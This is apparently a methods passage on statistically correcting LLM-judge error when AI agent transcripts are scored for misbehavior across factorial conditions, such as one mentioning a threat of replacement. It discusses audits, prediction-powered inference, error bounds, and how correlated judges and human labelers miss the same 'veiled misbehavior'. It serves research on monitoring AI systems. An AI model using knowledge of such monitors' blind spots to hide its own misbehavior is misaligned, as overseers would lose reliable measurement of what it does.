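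The gap between the methods is much larger with weak judges. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons as labeled. The judges' *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ or the efficient estimator, 35 to 44 with the untuned method and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Intervals around the raw verdicts were narrow, but in several comparisons they never contained the true rate.

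This ranking applies when each condition is corrected separately. It doesn't cover a Rogan–Gladen correction that uses the same *s* and *f* across four conditions, which can be more precise because it relies on more assumptions. In a summary for general readers, Chen and colleagues describe the audit-based approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

Social scientists have a related method for regressions on texts labeled by language models. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call it design-based supervised learning. It replaces each transcript's outcome with

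$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i)$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if a person labeled the transcript and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the known probability of choosing it for labeling. The prediction $g_i$ is a guess at the human label. It can be the judge's verdict, or it can come from a model that also uses other information, such as the transcript's length or a second judge's verdict. The researcher fits that model on one part of the labeled data and applies it to another, so that no transcript helps to predict its own label.

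If $g_i$ is the verdict and every transcript has the same chance of an audit, the average of these outcomes is the prediction-powered estimate with verdicts averaged over all 600 transcripts. With a one-in-six chance of an audit, a missed case found in an audit counts as 6 and a false positive as −5, because each audited transcript represents six. A logistic regression on these values gives a valid estimate of the interaction odds ratio even if the judge's errors depend on the condition, although ordinary software may reject outcomes below 0 or above 1.

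Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, they used GPT-3 to label the topics of 10,000 congressional bills and related the topic to three traits of the bill's sponsor. When half the bills were on the topic, the method reduced the typical error of the regression coefficients by 14% compared with using only the expert labels. The reduction was 31% when GPT-3 also received five examples, which made its labels more accurate.

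In the other 17 datasets, the goal was to estimate how common each category was. For misinformation, which the model recognized with 78% accuracy, combining its labels with 100 expert labels reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points. For toxicity, where accuracy was only 57%, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.9. These gains are small, but using the model's labels without correction gave typical errors of 9.2 points for misinformation and 34.9 for toxicity.

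### Calibrated scores

Some judges return a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) convert such scores into predicted labels with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. They fit the curve on one system's outputs and reuse it for others. To check whether the curve can be reused for a new system, they label a small sample of that system's outputs and test whether the average gap between the labels and the predictions is zero.

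The benchmark used 4,961 prompts and five systems, including one instructed to be unhelpful. With trusted labels for 5% of the outputs, the method ranked 99% of system pairs correctly at one-fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. Intervals around raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The unhelpful system failed the check because its labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the results show how well a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive one, not how well it matches people.

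Reusing a calibration curve is riskier in a factorial experiment for the same reason that reusing predictive values is. If a researcher calibrated the example judge's verdicts in the control condition and reused the curve in the others, the estimated misbehavior rate with both factors present would be 32% instead of 50%, and the estimated interaction would be 11 points instead of 20.

An audit of 100 transcripts would easily detect an 18-point gap like this one, but it would miss a 5-point gap more than half the time. Fitting the curve separately in each condition is safer, as is adding the average gap back to the estimate whether or not the gap is significant. The second option is a version of the audit correction that uses calibrated scores instead of verdicts.

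### Oversampling flagged transcripts

When misbehavior is rare, a simple random audit spends most of its labels on transcripts that are obviously clean. In the control condition, the judge flags about 81 of 600 transcripts, so a random audit of 100 includes only 13 or 14 of them. Researchers can choose more flagged transcripts, as long as they know each transcript's probability of selection and weight it by one divided by that probability:

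$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N+n}\sum_{\text{all}} \left[V_i + \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - V_i)\right]$$

For the efficient estimator, the best ratio of flagged to unflagged transcripts in the audit is

$$\frac{n_{\text{flagged}}}{n_{\text{unflagged}}} = \sqrt{\frac{s\,f}{(1-s)(1-f)}}$$

The true rate cancels out of this formula, so conditions with equal error rates have the same best split. For the example judge, the ratio is about 0.69, or 41 flagged and 59 unflagged transcripts out of 100. A rough guess at *s* and *f* is enough to plan the audit, because a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

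In the control condition, each audited flagged transcript then represents about two transcripts, and each audited unflagged one represents nearly nine. Without these weights, false positives would count far too heavily, the average correction would be −13 points instead of −3.5, and the estimated control rate would be about 0.5%.

With correct weights, oversampling reduces the standard error of the control rate from 2.2 to 1.8 points. It makes almost no difference when both factors are present, where the judge already flags nearly half the transcripts. The standard error of the interaction falls from 5.4 to 5.0 points. The gain would be larger if misbehavior were rare in every condition.

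The large weights on unflagged transcripts can make confidence intervals misleading. In the control condition, only about 1.2% of unflagged transcripts contain misbehavior, so people who read 59 of them will find no missed cases about half the time. The estimated rate will then be too low, and the usual standard error will include no uncertainty about missed cases. Each missed case they find adds about 1.5 percentage points to the estimated rate. Researchers should report how many missed cases people found and use an interval designed for small counts, especially in the control condition.

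### Reviewing only the flagged transcripts

Many studies have people check only the transcripts that the judge flagged. Unflagged transcripts then have no chance of an audit, so no weighting can account for the misbehavior among them. If people check every flagged transcript and are always right, the review removes all the false positives but doesn't count any of the cases the judge missed, so the confirmed rate is *sp*.

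With true rates of 10, 20, 20 and 50%, the example judge gives confirmed rates of 9, 18, 18 and 45%. The interaction is 18 percentage points instead of 20, and the ratio of odds ratios falls from 1.78 to 1.68. The ratio of risk ratios stays at 1.25, as it does for any judge with constant sensitivity and no false positives.

This kind of review also removes false interactions caused only by differences in the false-positive rate. In the example with the false 7-point interaction, the confirmed rates are 9, 18, 18 and 27%, which have no interaction in percentage points. But the review does not correct for differences in sensitivity. If the true joint rate is 50% and sensitivity falls to 60% when both factors are present, the confirmed interaction is only 3 points, and the ratio of risk ratios is 0.83, which is in the wrong direction.

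Checking every flag can also take more labels than an audit. With 600 transcripts per condition, the example judge raises about 630 flags across all conditions. If people also read a random 100 unflagged transcripts in each condition, they label about 1,030 in total and can estimate the full interaction without bias. The standard error is 4.0 points, compared with 5.1 if they labeled the same number at random and ignored the judge. Reviewers might be more likely to confirm the judge's verdicts if they assume it flagged everything they read, and mixing in the unflagged transcripts prevents that assumption.

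### Audits compared with corrections by error rate

The table compares ways of using 400 human labels to estimate the 20-point interaction. Every method that uses the judge also uses 500 transcripts per condition without human labels. The last column shows the average result if the judge's sensitivity falls to 60% when both factors are present. All the methods assume the human labels are correct.

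| Method | What must hold | Standard error | Chance of detecting the interaction | Average estimate if sensitivity falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, one *s* and *f* | Judge error is the same in all four conditions | 4.5 points | over 99% | 2 to 3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate *s* and *f* | Validation transcripts are random within each true class in each condition | 7.7 points | 74% | 20 points |
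| Human labels alone | Audit is random within each condition | 8.1 points | 69% | 20 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Audit is random within each condition | 6.2 points | 89% | 20 points |
| PPI++ | Audit is random within each condition | 5.4 points | 96% | 20 points |
| Efficient estimator, flagged transcripts oversampled | Audit probabilities are known and above zero | 5.0 points | 98% | 20 points |

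The standard errors and detection rates assume the judge's error is constant. If its sensitivity fell to 60% with both factors present, the audit estimates would become less precise but stay unbiased. The standard error of PPI++ would rise from 5.4 to about 6.1 points.

All of these methods would need more than 400 labels to estimate ratios precisely. With 400, PPI++ would give a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.2 for the ratio of risk ratios, compared with 0.8 to 2.0 for the shared correction.

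The shared correction has the smallest standard error, but a bias of 3 points would make its typical error as large as that of PPI++. A 5-point change in sensitivity when both factors are present is enough to cause that much bias. A validation set of 400 labels is too small to rule out such a change, because with 50 misbehaving transcripts in each condition, the difference in sensitivity between two conditions has a standard error of about 6 points.

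## Conclusions without labels in every condition

Researchers who can't audit every condition can still calculate how large the judge's errors would have to be to produce their result, or report every value of the interaction that fits the data. Replacing human labels with agreement between judges is much riskier, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### Explaining an interaction away

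Suppose the observed rates are 13.5, 22, 22 and 47.5%, and the example judge's error rates (90% sensitivity, 5% false positives) hold in the first three conditions. The true rates there are then 10, 20 and 20%. Without an interaction in percentage points, the true joint rate would be 30%. If *r* is the joint rate that means no interaction, the judge's false-positive rate with both factors present would have to be

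$$f_{11} = \frac{q_{11} - s_{11}\,r}{1 - r}$$

With sensitivity still at 90%, this is (0.475 − 0.27)/0.70, or about 29%. If the judge missed nothing in that condition, correct flags would account for more of the observed rate, and a false-positive rate of 25% would be enough. No lower rate could explain the interaction away. The thresholds are lower on the other scales:

| Scale | Joint rate for no interaction | False-positive rate needed, 90% sensitivity | False-positive rate needed, 100% sensitivity |
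|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30% | 29% | 25% |
| Odds ratio | 36% | 24% | 18% |
| Risk ratio | 40% | 19% | 12.5% |

A small number of labels can rule out a false-positive rate of 25%. If the judge flags one of 30 randomly chosen clean transcripts from the condition with both factors, the exact 95% interval for its false-positive rate there has an upper limit of about 17%. Even if the judge had a 17% false-positive rate and no misses, the true joint rate would be about 37% and the interaction about 7 points. The same labels wouldn't rule out judge error as the explanation for an interaction on the risk-ratio scale.

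If half the transcripts show misbehavior, finding 30 clean ones means reading about 60. Those 60 human labels alone would put the true joint rate between roughly 38 and 62%, a range that also excludes 30%. The calculation is therefore most useful before any labeling, when it shows which condition and which kind of error matter most.

The thresholds in the table ignore sampling error in the observed rates. With 500 transcripts per condition, the observed 17-point interaction has a margin of error of about 7.4 points. A false-positive rate of about 19% with both factors present, or 14% if the judge missed nothing, would make the interaction statistically insignificant. Finding one false positive in 30 doesn't rule out a rate of 14%. With 100 transcripts per condition, a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 6% would be enough to make the interaction insignificant.

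Errors in the other three conditions also affect the measured interaction. If the false-positive rate were 10% in the control condition and zero with either factor alone, a rate of 13% with both factors would account for the whole interaction. That pattern is unlikely, since control transcripts are usually the easiest to judge. If the false-positive rate instead rose to 10% with either factor alone, it would have to reach 37% with both factors to account for the interaction.

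The calculation also works when no interaction is observed, as would be the case if the observed joint rate were 30.5%. A true interaction of 10 points would then go undetected if the judge's sensitivity with both factors present fell to about 69%.

Epidemiologists have used similar calculations. *The effect of disease misclassification*, a study of Gulf War illness, recalculated the interaction between a gene and hearing nerve gas alarms for a range of assumed specificities. It took the interaction as established and used it to estimate how specific each definition of the illness was. A researcher who is testing whether an interaction exists can't make that assumption.

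### VanderWeele and Li's bound

A simpler bound for single effects requires no knowledge of the error rates themselves, only of how much they change. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, compare a condition with a factor (subscript 1) to one without it (subscript 0). If the factor doesn't lower the true rate, then

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} \geq \frac{q_1/q_0}{\max(s_1/s_0,\; f_1/f_0)}$$

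Every flag is either correct or a false positive, so a change in the judge's error can multiply the observed rate by at most the larger of the two ratios in the denominator. Dividing the observed risk ratio by that larger ratio gives a lower bound on the true risk ratio, because the result is at most the risk ratio that constant error would produce, which is never larger than the true one. A change in the judge's error can therefore fully explain an observed risk ratio only if the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate rises by a factor at least as large as the observed risk ratio.

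In the example, the first factor raises the observed rate from 22% to 47.5% when the second is present, a risk ratio of 2.16. For judge error alone to cause this increase, the false-positive rate would have to rise from 5% to at least 10.8%, because sensitivity is already 90% and can't double. This bound is loose because it ignores the true rates, which determine how many transcripts each kind of error can affect. If the true rate were 20% in both conditions, the false-positive rate would have to reach 37%, or 34% if the judge missed no misbehavior.

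VanderWeele and Li also recommend calculating how much error would move the confidence interval to include no effect. They illustrate this with a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, which found that low social support during pregnancy was associated with depression (odds ratio 1.51, interval 1.03 to 2.22). The concern was that depression affected how the women reported their support. Under some assumptions about the errors, depression would have to change the odds of a given report by a factor of 1.51 to explain the estimate away, but a factor of 1.03 would move the interval's lower limit to 1, which means no effect.

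The theorem covers one effect at a time, and dividing an observed ratio of risk ratios by the largest change in error doesn't give a valid lower bound on an interaction. In the earlier example with true rates of 1, 5, 5 and 25%, the observed ratio was 1.79 although the true ratio was 1. The error was constant, so the division would leave 1.79 as the lower bound. The method fails because an interaction is one risk ratio divided by another, so a lower bound on it requires an upper bound on the risk ratio in the denominator, which the theorem doesn't provide.

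If the judge never flags a clean transcript, its errors can change the ratio of risk ratios only by the factor $s_{11}s_{00}/(s_{10}s_{01})$, so limits on the sensitivities bound the distortion. Sensitivities of 90% in the control and joint conditions and 80% in the other two would turn a true ratio of 1 into 1.27, although no two sensitivities differ by a factor of more than 1.125.

Even with false positives, changes in judge error can shift an interaction measured in percentage points by at most three times the largest change in an error rate. An observed interaction of 17 points can therefore be entirely due to changes in judge error only if some error rate differs from its control value by at least 17/3, or about 5.7, points. Researchers can report this figure without knowing *s* or *f*.

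*E-values for effect heterogeneity and approximations for causal interaction* (Mathur, Smith and colleagues, 2022) provides measures of how strong confounding would have to be to explain away an interaction, but random assignment already prevents confounding in an experiment scored by an automated judge.

### Ranges when validation labels leave gaps

Validation labels sometimes cover only some of the transcripts in a condition. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, handle this by sorting transcripts into types according to features such as length, task and number of tool calls. Where the validation set contains both true classes of a type, they correct that type's observed rate with its own *s* and *f*. For the remaining types, they allow any true rate from 0 to 100%. If the covered types contribute ν to the overall rate and the uncovered types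 make up a share ρ of the transcripts, then

$$\nu \leq p \leq \nu + \rho$$

In their example, which measures an agent's success, the covered types contribute 44.5 percentage points to the success rate and the other types make up 20% of transcripts. The success rate is therefore between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%, but extrapolating the judge's error rates from short transcripts gives 43.1%, which is below this range.

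For an interaction, the uncertainty from all four conditions adds up. Suppose the covered transcripts contribute 9 percentage points to the misbehavior rate with neither factor, 18 with each factor alone, and 45 with both, and 10% of the transcripts in each condition are of an uncovered type. The interaction could then be anywhere from −2 to 38 points. If only the condition with both factors had uncovered transcripts, and the other true rates were known to be 10, 20 and 20%, the interaction would be between 15 and 25 points. If that condition had no validation labels, the range would be 100 points wide.

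The method assumes that the judge's error depends only on a transcript's type and true class. The judge's average error rates can therefore differ between conditions that produce different mixes of transcript types. But if the judge treats two otherwise identical transcripts differently because one mentions a threat of replacement, the range may not contain the true rate.

Using more features makes the assumption more plausible, but it also creates more types of transcript, and each type needs its own labels. In a simulation with 48 types, 600 validation labels adequately covered only 21% of the transcripts, and 4,800 labels covered 81%. Point estimates that filled the gaps with pooled error rates were wrong by an average of 19 points with 600 labels and 8 points with 4,800. A random audit of 12% of the transcripts had an average error of about 2 points.

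Researchers can also obtain a range by setting limits on the error rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that if sensitivity is at least $s_{\min}$ and the false-positive rate is at most $f_{\max}$, then

$$\frac{q - f_{\max}}{1 - f_{\max}} \leq p \leq \frac{q}{s_{\min}}$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 100%. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is at least 85% and its false-positive rate is at most 5% in every condition, though both may vary within those limits. The observed rates of 13.5, 22, 22 and 47.5% then imply an interaction between 2 and 36 points. The size is very uncertain, but the direction is not. With limits of 80% and 10%, the range is −9 to 50 points, and even the direction is unknown. Sampling error would widen both ranges.

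These limits need evidence from outside the judge's verdicts on the experiment.

### Agreement among several judges

In theory, three judges can reveal their own error rates without any human labels. The idea goes back at least to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It requires that, among transcripts with the same true class, one judge's mistakes don't make another judge's mistakes more or less likely. The covariance between the verdicts of judges *j* and *k* is then

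$$c_{jk} = p(1-p)\,J_j J_k$$

because the only reason their flags coincide more often than chance is that misbehavior attracts flags from both. Three judges provide three such covariances. Together with each judge's observed rate and a measure of how all three verdicts vary together, these determine *p* and every judge's *s* and *f*, as long as every *J* is positive. Two judges don't provide enough information.

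The method fails when judges share mistakes, because shared mistakes also make their verdicts agree. If the three judges are identical copies of the example judge, they always agree, so the formula gives all three perfect accuracy and estimates true rates equal to the observed ones. The interaction stays at 17 points after correction instead of rising to 20. If all three copies have more false positives when both factors are present, the false 7-point interaction from the earlier example also remains, and the judges' agreement makes it look confirmed.

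Real judges share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, although the models come from different companies. Each was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By a standard formula for correlated measurements, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

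*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight ones. But a mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to fewer than four independent ones, and its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models (91.5% against 93.3%).

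Without independence or outside calibration, the verdicts place no limit on the true rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove this by pointing out that judges who respond the same way to clean and misbehaving transcripts could produce any pattern of verdicts, so a true rate of 1% fits the data as well as 99%. Assuming that misbehaving transcripts get at least as many flags as clean ones doesn't help, because both kinds could still be flagged equally often. Adding more judges doesn't help either.

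### Latent class models for repeated verdicts

A latent class model treats each transcript's true class as unknown and estimates the values of *p*, *s* and *f* that best fit the observed verdicts. Researchers can fit one to repeated verdicts from a single judge. If repeated verdicts on the same transcript were independent given its true class, the number of flags would follow a mixture of two binomial distributions, one with flag probability *s* and the other with flag probability *f*. Three verdicts per transcript would then be enough to estimate all three values, again assuming a positive *J*.

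A judge that is wrong about a transcript once is likely to be wrong about it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on 250 items. Each model judged whether an item's answer matched a reference answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 verdicts in total. On the 150 items from the easier benchmark, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts contained as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

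This consistency makes the binomial model overestimate accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted the model separately for each of 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, by a median of 31 percentage points, and none of its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the value calculated from human labels.

Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each transcript its own probability of being flagged. These probabilities vary around *s* for one class and around *f* for the other, and one extra parameter describes how strongly repeated verdicts are correlated. When that parameter is unknown, two different sets of error rates can fit four verdicts per transcript equally well. Five verdicts are enough to determine the error rates for almost all parameter values, but no number is enough if the judge always repeats its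 first verdict.

This model did much better in the tests. Its 95% intervals for the true rate contained the human-labeled value in about 90% of the combinations. Its intervals for the false-positive rate contained the human-labeled value in 90% of the combinations on the easier benchmark and 57% on the harder one. But on the easier benchmark, the intervals for the false-positive rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they would rarely show whether that rate differs between conditions.

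The results also depended heavily on the quality of the judge:

| *J* | Combinations | Average error in the estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points |

The last row includes seven combinations in which *J* was zero or negative, although the model assumes it is positive. Even in the first row, errors of 2.7 points in all four conditions could add up to an error of nearly 11 points in an interaction.

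In simulations, the correction failed as verdicts became more consistent. With a true rate of 30% and a *J* of 0.75, counting one verdict per item overestimated the rate by about 7.5 points. With ten verdicts per item, the beta-binomial model reduced the bias to −1.6 points when the correlation between verdicts was 0.5. The bias rose to 5.3 points at a correlation of 0.75 and to 8.2 at 0.9, which is no better than using a single verdict. Such high correlations are realistic, since six of the seven models exceeded 0.7 on the easier benchmark with its standard prompt.

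The extension for treatment effects is even less suitable for a factorial experiment, because it assumes that the treatment doesn't change the judge's error rates. Fitting the model separately in each condition would avoid that assumption but give wide intervals in all four. Zhang and Martinez say that prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning need weaker assumptions when human labels for a random sample are available and the goal is to estimate a rate.

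### Errors in the human labels

Human labels can be wrong, so comparing a judge with them measures agreement with people rather than accuracy. Medical researchers call the resulting figures "apparent" sensitivity and specificity. The bias in these figures depends on whether the judge and the labelers make the same mistakes.

Suppose again that people catch 95% of misbehavior and wrongly flag 1% of clean transcripts. At a true rate of 50%, people would label 48 of every 100 transcripts as misbehavior, 47.5 of them correctly. If the example judge's errors were independent of theirs, it would flag about 42.8 of those 48, for an apparent sensitivity of 89.1% instead of 90%. The other 52 transcripts would include 2.5 cases of misbehavior that people missed. The judge would flag most of these, and each flag would count as a false positive, raising its apparent false-positive rate to 9.1%, almost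 twice the real 5%.

The table also covers a judge that misses every case people miss. Its overall error rates stay the same, and its false positives remain independent of people's.

| True rate | Apparent *s* and *f*, independent errors | Apparent *s* and *f*, shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.6%, 5.5% | 87.0%, 5.0% |
| 50% | 89.1%, 9.1% | 93.8%, 4.8% |

If the judge and the human labelers make independent errors, the judge's error rates appear to differ between the two conditions even though its real error rates, and the labelers', are constant. A researcher could mistake this for a real difference in the judge's error rates. Correcting the observed 17-point interaction with the apparent rates from the control condition would give 22 points instead of the true 20. If the judge and the labelers miss the same cases, the judge appears more accurate than it is when the true misbehavior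 rate is higher, and human labels can't reveal the veiled misbehavior that both miss.

If researchers know the people's error rates, and the people's errors are independent of the judge's, they can calculate the judge's real *s* and *f* with Choi and colleagues' equations. When the errors may be related, *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives a range of possible values instead. In one study, a rapid COVID-19 test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with PCR results. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and has no false positives, Obradović estimated that the rapid test really missed between 20% and 23.9%.

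Judges may also disagree with people for reasons other than error. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied the most confident mistakes of a classifier called Jev, where a mistake was any departure from the human labels. Language-model judges gave the same answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. This could reflect shared mistakes, but on rating scales with several levels, all the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a shared tendency to rate lower could produce that pattern. On six sets of such ratings, individual human raters matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51 to 73% of the time.

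If two people label the same transcripts independently, without seeing the condition or the judge's verdict, their disagreements show where the definition of misbehavior is unclear. Suppose both people see misbehavior in 9% of transcripts with neither factor, 18% with each factor alone, and 44% with both, and they disagree about another 2%, 4% and 12%, respectively. Counting the disputed transcripts as clean gives an interaction of 17 points, while counting them as misbehavior gives 23. The interaction is positive either way, but its size depends on how the researcher resolves the disputes, because most of the disputed transcripts come from the condition with both factors.
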